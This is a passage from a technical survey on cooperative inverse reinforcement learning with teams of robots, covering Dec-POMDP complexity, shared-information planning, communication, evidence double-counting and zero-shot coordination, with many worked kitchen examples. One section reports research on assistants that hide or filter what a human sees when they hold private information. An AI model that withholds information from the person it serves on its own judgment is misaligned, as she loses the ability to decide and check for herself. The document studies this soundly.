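
For two such robots, the coordinator chooses a pair of rules, and after five steps there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs. With a shared view, it would choose among 16 joint actions. The hidden state also grows because it includes what each robot has seen. If each robot has 32 possible histories, the number of hidden states increases by a factor of up to 1,024.

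Private views also undermine the modified Bellman update of Malik and colleagues, which relies on the human knowing the full hidden state. She still knows θ but not what each robot has seen, so she has to choose one action that suits many possible combinations of histories.

### Why the general problem is so hard

Bernstein and colleagues studied the worst-case difficulty of such planning through a yes-or-no question. Given a Dec-POMDP, a number of steps and a target, does any joint policy earn at least the target on average? They proved that this question is NEXP-complete with two or more agents.

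NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time. A problem is in this class if someone could write down a guessed solution and check it in exponential time, which may multiply with each small addition to the problem's description. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one, so none of them is harder.

Planning for a team is in NEXP because a joint policy can be guessed and checked in exponential time. The policy lists an action for every history of every agent, and there are exponentially many histories, so writing it down takes exponential time. Once the policy is fixed, the agents have no choices left to make, and calculating its expected reward also takes at most exponential time. Finding the policy is harder, because the number of candidates is exponential in the number of histories.

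To show that no problem in the class is harder, Bernstein and colleagues used the puzzle of deciding whether a square floor can be tiled under rules about which kinds of tile may lie next to each other. A short description can specify an enormous floor, since a number with 30 binary digits can be about a billion. In the matching Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two positions at random and tells each agent one of them. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, for example if both agents got the same position but named different tiles.

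The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a complete, valid tiling beforehand. Interrogators question two witnesses in separate rooms for the same reason, since an invented story has to be consistent in every detail that either witness might be asked about. If each agent knew both positions, the pair could make up compatible answers on the spot without a complete tiling.

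The same paper compares this with planning for a single agent. Planning in a Markov decision process takes polynomial time. Planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and exact methods take exponential time. For a Dec-POMDP, a polynomial-time method is provably impossible, and any exact method probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. With three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the full state. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) reports that finding an approximate solution is also hard.

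The result carries over to CIRL games by a short argument, added here for illustration. Any two-agent Dec-POMDP can be turned into a CIRL game with private views by making its agents the robots, giving the human a single action that does nothing, and letting Θ contain a single value, so the robots have nothing to learn about her. Solving this game means solving the original Dec-POMDP, so a method that could solve every such game efficiently would also solve every two-agent Dec-POMDP efficiently. Conversely, the full game is a Dec-POMDP with n + 1 agents, in which θ is a part of the state that only the human observes, so the game is no harder than Dec-POMDPs in general. Private views among the robots are therefore enough to produce the full difficulty of Dec-POMDPs, even when every robot knows what the human wants.

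### How far solvers get

NEXP-completeness describes the worst case, but even small problems are hard to solve. In a standard test problem, two agents listen at two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The problem has two states, and each agent has three actions and two possible observations. Over four steps, each agent has 3¹⁵ (about 14 million) possible policies, which makes about 206 trillion pairs. The heuristic search method in *MAA* (2012) was apparently the first general method to find an optimal pair for four steps.

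One shortcut is to improve one agent's policy at a time while keeping the others fixed. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this can stop at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone but that is not the best for the team. This can happen in the kitchen game. Suppose p is 0.8 and both robots always make meal A, so they succeed half the time. If one robot starts to follow its own reading, the team succeeds only when the human wants A and that robot reads her correctly, which happens 40% of the time. Neither robot can improve the result alone, although the team would succeed 64% of the time if both switched together.

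Newer methods avoid parts of the search. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) describes a planner that considers the agents one after another, even though they act simultaneously. Each planning step then takes polynomial instead of doubly exponential time, but the planner has to look further ahead. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) gave up guaranteed optimality in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** to plan for longer games, partly by letting each agent remember only a window of recent observations. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers larger problems in which the state and the joint action fully determine what happens next, as in many navigation tasks.

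Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of team problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. The easier classes include problems in which each agent has its own part of the state, which the others neither affect nor observe. Two Mars rovers that work in separate areas roughly fit this description. If the reward is also a sum of separate terms and the observations together determine the state, the team's problem splits into one ordinary planning problem per agent.

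Helping one person does not fit this pattern easily, because all the robots' evidence about θ comes from the same human. Goldman and Zilberstein could sometimes remove such a common feature by reformulating the problem, but only when it did not affect the reward or how the state changes. Their reformulation cannot remove θ, because θ determines the reward.

### One robot with a private view

Even with one robot, the problem can be as hard as with several if the robot sees something the human does not. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) studies one human and one assistant who each see only part of the world. The paper points out that such games are equivalent to Dec-POMDPs with two agents, here the human and the assistant, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general.

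In the standard game, the human can always compute the robot's belief, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note. If the robot has a private view, she can only estimate its belief. With several such robots, she has several beliefs to estimate, and one signal may change them by different amounts.

Private information can also lead an assistant to hide things from the human for her benefit. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and will install one of them. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, and can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that any version she picks will work.

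Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative view. They proved that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes such actions. These actions don't always leave the human worse informed. For example, if she knows the assistant's policy, she can tell from a shortened list of versions which ones are compatible, which she could not tell from the full list.

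They also proved that some optimal pair avoids these actions if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited free messages. In a simulation with five products, the human saw one attribute of each product and the assistant saw the other attribute of up to five of them. The assistant could only hide products. When it had no private observations, hiding anything lowered the average reward. The more private observations it had, the more useful hiding became, until hiding destroyed too much of the human's information.

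Emmons and colleagues left games with several assistants to future work. Such games are further complicated because one robot's filtering may change what the other robots see as well as what the human sees.

### Planning from common information

Between sharing everything and sharing nothing lie the cases in which robots share some of what they see. The method of Nayyar and colleagues covers these, provided that the players put part of their data into a shared memory according to a fixed protocol. It has five stages:

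1. Separate the contents of the shared memory from each player's private data. The coordinator sees only the shared memory and prescribes how each player should use its private data.
2. Treat the coordinator's task as a POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the world state and every player's private data, and its actions are lists of prescriptions.
3. Solve that POMDP. Some optimal strategy depends only on the coordinator's belief about the hidden state, and the planner can find it by working backward from the last step.
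4. Dismiss the coordinator. Every player can read the shared memory, so each can work out which prescriptions the coordinator would have chosen. Conversely, the coordinator can imitate any joint policy of the team, so the best achievable reward is the same.
5. Translate the result back. Each player acts on its private data together with the belief that follows from the common data.

In a CIRL game θ belongs to the human's private data, along with anything else that only she has seen.

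The noisy kitchen shows how the common belief and the private data combine. Suppose both robots see robot 1's reading, only robot 2 sees its own, and the common reading indicates meal A. The common belief in A is 0.8. If the coordinator tells both robots to make A, they succeed 80% of the time. If it tells robot 1 to make A and robot 2 to follow its own reading, they succeed 64% of the time. Robot 2 should therefore ignore its own reading, even though it is as reliable as the common one. Acting on it would use more information but make robot 2's choice harder for robot 1 to predict.

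Nayyar and colleagues explain why the common data have this role. Robots with different private data form different beliefs, so no robot can use its own belief to predict exactly what the others will do. Beliefs based on common data are the same for everyone. A robot still cannot predict another's action with certainty, but it knows the exact rule the other uses to turn private data into an action.

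How much the method saves depends on how much private data accumulates. If the robots share every observation and action after a delay of s steps, each robot's private data never cover more than its last s observations. In the example with two observations and four actions, a delay of two steps leaves 256 rules per robot at every step, and a delay of five steps leaves 4³², however long the game lasts. If the robots instead share everything once every five steps, the number climbs from 16 to 4³² and then falls back to 16. If they never share anything, the coordinator learns nothing during the game and has to fix the entire plan in advance.

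The shared memory must retain everything, because the coordinator's belief update assumes perfect recall. The players must also follow the agreed joint policy, because a robot that departs from it invalidates the inferences that the other players draw from the shared memory.

### Beliefs about other robots' beliefs

When the team has agreed on a joint policy, each robot knows the rule the others use to choose actions from what they have seen. To predict another robot's action, it therefore needs only a probability distribution over what that robot has seen, and does not have to reason through an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

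If the robots have no agreed policy, perhaps because different companies built them, robot 1 has to work out how robot 2 chooses its actions. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) develops the interactive POMDP for this kind of problem. It describes planning from the point of view of one agent, who has beliefs about the state of the world and about possible models of the other agents. A model may include another agent's goals, senses and beliefs. Since those beliefs may be about the first agent, beliefs can nest inside one another forever, in which case no computer can solve the problem exactly.

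Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut off the nesting at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else's actions as random noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the others, a level-2 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-1 models, and so on. If an agent considers up to M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Such an agent may also mispredict another agent that reasons at a higher level than it does.

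Their version of the tiger problem shows how the extra beliefs help. Each agent hears the tiger's growl from the correct side 85% of the time. It also hears a creak when the other agent opens a door, with 90% accuracy. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves at random, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. An agent that treats the other as noise has to discount all its past evidence a little. An agent that models the other can estimate when the other became confident enough to open a door, and discard its old evidence only then.

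The interactive POMDP also covers agents with conflicting goals, but a team of robots serving one person has no such conflict. The team can use nested beliefs when its robots have not agreed on their policies. This takes more computation, but it lets each robot cope with partners whose policies it has not been told.

### What communication buys and costs

Robots that can talk may avoid much of this. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) adds a round of messages before each action and assumes that they arrive instantly and without errors. If sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward, no policy does better than one in which every agent reports everything it observes. This is because an agent that receives every report can work out what it would have known under a policy that shares less, and act the same way.

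Free messages also make planning easier, reducing its complexity from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single-agent POMDP. If the agents' observations together reveal the full state, planning takes polynomial time. In a CIRL game, the players regain a shared view if messages are free and every player reports everything except θ to the others.

When sending a message carries a penalty, the worst case is NEXP-complete again. A planner that handles every penalty must also handle penalties so high that the agents never send a message, which is the original problem without communication. Goldman and Zilberstein likewise found that allowing communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class they studied. This is consistent with the result for messages without a penalty, because their model allows penalties. They also found that exchanging observations is enough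 for optimal control, so the agents need no elaborate language.

In the kitchen game with two robots and one reading each, robot 1 can send its reading to robot 2 as a single bit. The gain in completed meals is p − max(p², ½), which is 0.16 at p = 0.8 and 0.10 at p = 0.6, and peaks at about 0.21 when p is about 0.71. The gain is smaller when readings are very good, because they rarely disagree, and when they are very poor, because they are hardly worth passing on. A reply from robot 2 would add nothing, because pooling two readings is no better than sharing one.

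A reply from robot 2 can help once each robot has three readings. Without communication, the robots then succeed 80.3% of the time. If robot 1 sends only its majority verdict, which takes one bit, and both robots follow it, they succeed 89.6% of the time. If robot 1 instead uses two bits to send the number of its readings that indicated A, robot 2 can combine all six readings and send back the decision in one more bit, which raises the success rate to 94.2%. The one-bit message adds 9.3 percentage points, mostly by making the robots act alike, and the longer exchange adds another 4.6 because the decision uses all six readings.

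A team can also decide case by case whether a message is worth its price. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* describes a teamwork algorithm called STEAM, in which an agent that sees that the joint goal has been reached announces it only if

τ · C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that some teammates have missed it, C_mt is the cost if they carry on needlessly, and C_c is the cost of the message. This takes almost no computation. An exact comparison of speaking with staying silent would have to sum over all the sequences of states and beliefs that might follow.

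*Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (2021) argues that the plans for messages and actions need to be designed together, because a message is useful only to the extent that it improves the robots' actions. In the kitchen at p = 0.8, sending a reading is useless if the receiver will follow its own sensor anyway.

When robots have private views, one robot's action is also evidence about what it saw, so the other can benefit from watching, which it couldn't when they shared a view. If robot 1 adds its item first and robot 2 watches, robot 2 can tell which meal robot 1 has chosen and complete it. The pair succeeds 80% of the time without a message, although the meal takes an extra step.

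### Counting the same evidence twice

A robot can easily count that evidence more than once. Suppose robot 1 reads the human's signal as A, with 80% accuracy. Robots 2 and 3 have not seen her, so they watch robot 1 and copy its choice. Robot 4 then sees three robots adding items of meal A. One reading at 80% accuracy multiplies the odds in favour of A by four. If robot 4 starts from even odds and treats the three actions as independent readings, it gets odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, or a belief of 98.5%. All three actions come from one reading, so the correct odds are 4 to 1, or a belief of 80%.

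The error can reverse a decision. For example, robot 4 might also have two independent readings of its own that indicate meal B, each of which divides the odds in favour of A by four. If it counts robot 1's reading once, as it should, the odds are 4/16, or a 20% belief in A. Counting that reading three times raises the odds to 64/16, or an 80% belief in A, so robot 4 favours A even though the evidence favours B.

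Two robots are enough to produce the same effect. Robot 1 acts on its reading, robot 2 copies it, and robot 1 treats the copy as confirmation. Robot 1's odds rise from 4 to 16, although neither robot has new evidence about the human. Each further exchange can multiply the odds again. This would be particularly harmful in a CIRL game, where a robot that is nearly certain about θ has little reason to ask the human or wait for her next signal.

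To avoid the error, a robot has to consider why the others acted as they did. The belief update of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi includes the other agent's possible observations and the beliefs it would have formed from them. Robot 4 would then calculate how likely robots 2 and 3 were to add items of meal A given what they could see. If they were certain to copy robot 1, their actions have the same probability under either meal, so they leave the odds unchanged. The method of Nayyar and colleagues gives the same answer when the robots share their actions and follow an agreed policy, since the coordinator knows every robot's rule.

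If the robots can exchange messages, a simpler remedy is for them to report what they saw instead of what they concluded. If each report includes the time of the observation and which robot made it, a receiver can recognize an observation it has already counted. If a report contains only "80% sure of A", the receiver cannot tell whether the sender saw the human or merely watched another robot.

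## Theory: agreeing on one plan among several good ones

Robots that have shared all their evidence can still fail if several joint policies are equally good and each robot follows a different one. A single computer can find an optimal joint policy, but separately built players may not follow it, because another computer may find a different policy with the same value.

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished computing an optimal pair of policies from "solving" a CIRL game, because a real robot must also deal with coordination problems and with uncertainty about the other player's strategy. In a footnote, they left the case of several optimal pairs to future work and cited *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999).

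### Choosing roles in the kitchen

Suppose that in the kitchen game the human's signal is perfectly clear but the robots have not agreed on roles. All n robots know which meal she wants, but together they still have to add all n of its items at the same moment. There are n! ways to assign the items, all equally good. If each robot picks an item at random, all nⁿ combinations are equally likely, so the chance of success is

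n! / nⁿ,

which is 50% for two robots, 22% for three and 9% for four. A clearer signal from the human would not help, since the robots have nothing left to learn about θ.

Identical robots cannot do better in a single attempt unless something distinguishes them. If they all run the same program, which picks item i with probability qᵢ, they succeed with probability n! · q₁ · … · qₙ, which is largest when all the qᵢ are equal. A deterministic program always fails, because every copy picks the same item. Installing the same software in every robot therefore solves the problem only if each robot also has something unique, such as a serial number, that determines its role.

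A planner that works backward from the end of a task needs the value of each later situation. Boutilier noted that if the agents may fail to coordinate in a situation, it is worth less than an optimal joint policy would earn, and how much less depends on how they settle on a plan. Boutilier therefore added the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. Value iteration can then include the chances of coordinating now and later, and the agents can decide whether to face a coordination problem or avoid it.

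In an illustrative version, three robots cook every evening. They can attempt the full meal, worth 1, or make a plain dish that needs no roles and is worth 0.4. They choose roles at random until the meal succeeds once, and then keep them. The extra state records whether the roles are settled. With a discount factor of 0.9, settled roles are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value V of unsettled roles satisfies

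V = 2/9 · (1 + 0.9 · 10) + 7/9 · 0.9 · V, so V ≈ 7.4.

Making the plain dish every evening is worth 4, which is less than attempting the meal, so the robots should attempt the meal and accept some early failures. If they cook only once, attempting the meal is worth 0.22 and they should make the plain dish instead. The better choice switches from the plain dish to the meal at a discount factor of 4/7. A planner that assumes the robots will coordinate would attempt the meal in every case.

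### Fixed roles, a planner or repetition

In an earlier paper, *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier discussed two general ways to settle on a plan: a designer can impose a convention, or the agents can learn one.

An imposed convention is the remedy that adds the least overhead while the robots are working. The designer numbers the robots and the items, and robot i adds item i. The team succeeds every time without sending messages. But someone has to number the whole team. If two manufacturers each ship a robot numbered 1, both robots add the same item every time, which is worse than choosing at random. Also, if a robot breaks down, no other robot adds its item.

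A central planner can adapt to such changes. It picks any one of the n! assignments and tells each robot its item, which takes three bits per robot in a team of five. The team then depends on the planner and its connections, and the robots must already agree on which machine is the planner. The human could instead assign the roles by pointing, but this would take up to n − 1 of her actions, and every robot would have to recognize which one she meant.

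Without a designer or planner, the robots can learn roles by repeating the task. The table compares two rules, using results calculated here for illustration. Under the first, every robot chooses again at random after a failed meal. Under the second, any robot that was the only one to choose its item keeps it, and the others choose at random among the remaining items.

| Robots | Chance of success at the first attempt | Average attempts if all choose again | Average attempts if robots keep uncontested items |
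|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9% | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4% | 26 | 3.5 |

The second rule is much faster for large teams, but the human still has to put up with two or three failed meals. The robots must also see one another's choices or infer them from movements. Roles learned for one meal may not carry over to the other, although Boutilier's 1999 paper illustrates the benefits of generalizing a coordination mechanism.

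The rule for learning roles is itself a convention. If both robots always gave way when they clashed, neither would ever add the item. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo driverless cars that hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Such caution works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars that follow the same policy can block each other.

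### Training that avoids arbitrary conventions

Many artificial agents learn to cooperate through self-play, in which one training run produces the policies of all the players. They can then develop conventions that work perfectly among agents trained together but fail with other partners. Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without prior agreement or practice.

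Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine because their reward is higher. But those nine differ only in their arbitrary labels, so two separately trained agents match with probability 1/9 and get an average reward of 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one with a different reward.

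Their method, other-play, finds the tenth lever by changing the training objective. Let J be the expected reward and π¹ and π² the two players' policies. Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximizes

the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over φ in Φ,

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. During training, each agent sees its own random relabelling of the same game, so a policy that relies on arbitrary labels earns little. Hu and colleagues proved that if every designer uses other-play, no designer gains by switching to another training rule, and that no other arrangement with this property earns more. The proof assumes that the designers have no common labels for states and actions.

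They tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. A perfect score is 25. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with partners from the same training run but 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the average with partners from other runs to 15.32, while the average with partners from the same run stayed at about 24. Among agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable, other-play raised the average with partners from other runs from 17.65 to 22.07.

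Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two. This is a small trial of one game, but it suggests that policies without arbitrary conventions also work better with people.

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns them instead, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

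In the kitchen, however, other-play cannot assign the roles, because "Robot i adds item i" relies on the kind of arbitrary label that the method removes. If each robot sees the items under its own random relabelling, its choice is effectively random, and the team again succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ. Other-play can still determine when the team should fall back on the plain dish. With that dish worth 0.4, two robots should attempt the meal, which succeeds half the time, and three should make the plain dish.

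### Settling the choice during the task

When the options are identical, the players need a signal that arises during the task. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, added such a signal to other-play. In their method, MATE, each agent can see where its partner is attending. Training rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner is about to attend to.

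In the simplest test, two agents must choose the same one of five cards. They have seven steps in which to point at cards and then choose privately. Self-play agents matched every time with familiar partners but only at the chance rate with unfamiliar ones. Other-play agents matched at the chance rate with both. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with familiar partners and 82% of the time with unfamiliar ones. Removing the relabelling, the view of the partner's attention or the training on relevant objects reduced MATE's performance with unfamiliar partners to chance.

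The cooking simulation OvercookedV2 is closer to a CIRL game because only one agent sees the recipe, and the other must infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. With unfamiliar partners, MATE scored 132 on average, other-play 117 and self-play 104. The other-play average has a standard error of about 11, so MATE's advantage over other-play is uncertain. All the tests paired two artificial agents, so they do not show whether a person could use the signal.

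MATE trains agents to focus on the same object, while the kitchen robots have to choose different ones. Benintendi and colleagues leave division of labour to future work, but a similar exchange could in principle assign roles. Suppose two kitchen robots point at the items they intend to add and choose again at random whenever they clash. After seven rounds of pointing and a final choice, they still clash with probability (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Clashes during the pointing rounds waste a few gestures but don't spoil a meal.

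### Language models and shared instructions

To test whether robots controlled by language models could reason their way to a common choice, Hayler and colleagues used a two-player game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them. If the players have agreed on what the light means, using it earns them 10 points. If Bob is equally likely to read the light correctly or incorrectly, using it earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5.

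Most of the models did worse than this. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro found that nothing favoured either meaning but still used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Some programs that the models wrote to play the game put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched "cat" with "on", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order is also a fragile convention, since in German "dog" (*Hund*) comes before "cat" (*Katze*).

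The models did worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, although it had no consistent convention to share with its copy. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also failed often in seven of nine coordination tasks. Newer models did not reliably do better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

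Hayler and colleagues then gave every model the same short instruction to avoid signals and roles that could just as well be swapped. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. Failure rates fell in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but the models also became too cautious to form a useful convention when a game gave them time to form one. In the kitchen, every working assignment of roles could be swapped for another, so robots following this instruction would reject them all. Separate manufacturers could agree on a short text more easily than on a complete joint policy, but for a team like this the text would have to include a way to assign roles.

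### Learning a joint policy over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which the human and the assistant reach a joint policy through repeated play. In each of T rounds, the human observes her current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of her preferences is fixed before play begins. Unlike the robot in the original CIRL game, the assistant learns each round's reward, so it can discover good responses by trial and error.

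The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed joint policy in hindsight:

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed joint policy) − (total reward the pair earned).

The factor α is the fraction of the best total that the pair aims to match. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the paper gives efficient learning rules whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero at least as fast as T^(−1/4).

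The 63% comes from the difficulty of computing a good joint policy. An assistant's policy assigns a response to each human action, and the human picks the action-response pair that suits her preference best. A new pair adds less value when the policy already offers many good ones, a property called submodularity. Efficient algorithms for such problems can guarantee a fraction of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more (unless RP = NP) applies even if a single player chooses both policies, so better coordination cannot raise the fraction.

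The T^(3/4) rate includes the loss from coordinating. The human's learning rule picks a target joint policy and changes it only about √T times, while the assistant's rule adapts quickly, using a separate learner for each human action. A learner that has to follow p changes over T rounds loses about √(T · p) in total, which for p = √T is √(T · √T) = T^(3/4).

The pair can avoid most of this loss if they agree on a code before play. The human then announces each change with a short sequence of actions, the assistant decodes it, and the regret grows only as about √T. If we ignore constants and logarithms, reducing the average shortfall to 0.01 takes 100 million rounds without the code and 10,000 with it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether a pair can achieve the faster rate without prior agreement. Their guarantees also require the human to follow a prescribed learning rule, which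 real people may not do.

A team of robots could use these results by acting as one assistant with many joint actions, but the guarantee would be much weaker. The main term of the regret bound grows with the number of assistant actions to the power 3/4. Five robots with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions, so this term is 64 times as large as for one robot. To guarantee the same average shortfall, the team would need 64⁴, or about 17 million, times as many rounds. According to the paper, the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so the team may need fewer rounds than this. The robots would also need a common source of random numbers, because learning rules of this kind choose partly at random.

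If each robot learned separately, the guarantee would not apply. The proof pairs one player who rarely changes policy with one who adapts quickly. With two adaptive robots, each would keep changing the conditions under which the other learns. The paper also leaves open games in which the assistant has private information and long games in which one preference persists. A CIRL game with a team of robots that have private views has both features.

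### One round of reasoning, and what robots would have to share

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid a long learning period by deriving the meaning of a signal from the task itself. Their method, pragmatic-pedagogic best response, builds four models in turn:

1. H0 is a human who works alone and ignores the robot.
2. R1 is a literal robot that expects H0. It usually picks the best response but sometimes makes a mistake.
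3. H2 is a pedagogic human who expects R1.
4. R3 is a pragmatic robot that expects H2. This is the robot that actually acts.

The block-building game shows why R1 has to make occasional mistakes. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the prior probability of shape A is 0.2. If R1 never made mistakes, it would complete shape B whatever the human did. Neither placement would then be better for her, so R1 could not infer the shape from her choice.

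With a moderate error rate (a rationality coefficient of 1), R1 follows her block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time. If she places hers on top, it wrongly adds another on top 12% of the time. The values for H2 are then:

| Shape she wants | Value of placing at the side | Value of placing on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

H2 therefore signals A with the side and B with the top, and R3 interprets her placement accordingly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare this convention to a Schelling focal point, a choice people make because they expect others to find it obvious, such as meeting at noon. Here one choice stands out because the players share an idea of how a person would work alone.

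R3 and H2 are an optimal pair when every goal has its own signal and, after any signal, the pair can still get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The method checks both conditions before it returns a set of signals. The proof does not cover games in which one action suits several goals and so only narrows down the possible goals.

The method cannot give meaning to a purely arbitrary signal. A person working alone has no reason to prefer the light on or off, whether she sees a cat or a dog. R1 therefore learns nothing from the light, H2 has no reason to prefer either setting, and the check fails. Hu and colleagues found a related limit when they tried stepwise reasoning in Hanabi. Separately trained agents never averaged more than 2.5 points out of 25 at any of the five levels of reasoning. They noted that such methods must also fail with the levers.

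Several robots using the method would need the same model of the person working alone, because every signal gets its meaning from that model. They would also have to stop at the same level, since R1 and R3 can interpret the same action differently. In general they would need the same prior too, but in the block game the signals are the same for any prior strictly between 0 and 1 and any error rate above zero.

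Even then, they would have to agree on roles. Once R3 knows the goal, it chooses at random among the best responses. In the kitchen, each robot would pick one of the n! correct assignments at random and carry out its own part. Each robot would be equally likely to take any item, so the team would again succeed with probability n!/nⁿ.

A focal point could help here too. If the robots stand in different places, one assignment will usually require the least total movement. Every robot that can see the whole room can calculate that assignment and take its own part in it. This method relies on a real difference between the assignments, as with the 0.9 lever, and needs no agreed numbering. It fails when two assignments tie for the least movement, and it can fail when the robots measure distances differently.

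## Theory: robots with different models of the human

Robots that watch the same person take the same action can still disagree about what she wants. Each robot applies Bayes' rule to the action using a prior and a model of how she chooses, and robots from different manufacturers may differ in either.

### Different priors

In the block-building game, suppose a literal robot starts with a 40% belief in shape A. When the human places her block at the side, the robot raises that belief to 57% and completes A. A literal robot that starts at 20% raises its belief to 33% and completes B. The same evidence multiplies both robots' odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds never changes. With enough evidence both approach certainty, but the team may have to act before then.

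The pragmatic robot of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac removes the disagreement if the human is perfectly rational, because it then infers A from a block at the side whatever its prior. If she is slightly erratic, pragmatic reasoning can make the disagreement worse. In a calculation added here for illustration, two pragmatic robots have priors of 20% and 5% for A, the human has a rationality coefficient of 5, and the literal robot they imagine has a coefficient of 1. A block at the side raises the first robot's belief in A to 71% and the second's to only 11%. Each robot works out how the human would teach a literal robot that shares its prior. With a prior of 5%, the literal robot would probably complete B whatever she did, so a human who wanted B would have little reason to avoid the side.

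### Different readings of one action

Robots with the same prior can also disagree. Milli and Dragan give the example of a person who stays on the pavement beside a lawn. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden, and a pragmatic robot becomes certain.

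A two-robot version of the cooking game, again an illustration, shows how such a difference spoils a meal. A sandwich again takes one meat and two bread, and soup one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. Both robots start with a 55% belief in soup. The agreed plan has two steps:

1. Robot 1 prepares meat and robot 2 holds back. The human waits if she wants a sandwich and prepares tomatoes if she wants soup, as in the two-player solution.
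2. Robot 1 adds bread. Robot 2 adds bread for a sandwich or tomatoes for soup.

The human wants a sandwich, so she waits. A pragmatic robot concludes from the wait that she wants a sandwich. A literal robot expects her to prepare something useful, so it treats the wait as a mistake. If it models a mistake as a random choice among her four options, a wait is equally likely under both recipes, and the probability it assigns to soup stays at 55%.

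If robot 2 is the literal one, it adds tomatoes and expects the human to add the rest. They end up with one meat, one bread and one portion of tomatoes, which makes neither meal. If robot 1 is the literal one, they still make the sandwich, because robot 1 adds bread either way.

No other signal from the human would help the first team. If she prepares bread, the literal robot thinks a sandwich is slightly more likely (55%), because bread is one of two sensible openings for a sandwich and one of three for soup. But the agreed solution never uses bread as a signal, so a pragmatic robot that models mistakes in the same way learns nothing from it. That robot still thinks she wants soup, and because the bread is already prepared, it prepares the tomatoes. Her other two options, preparing meat or tomatoes, would themselves spoil the sandwich.

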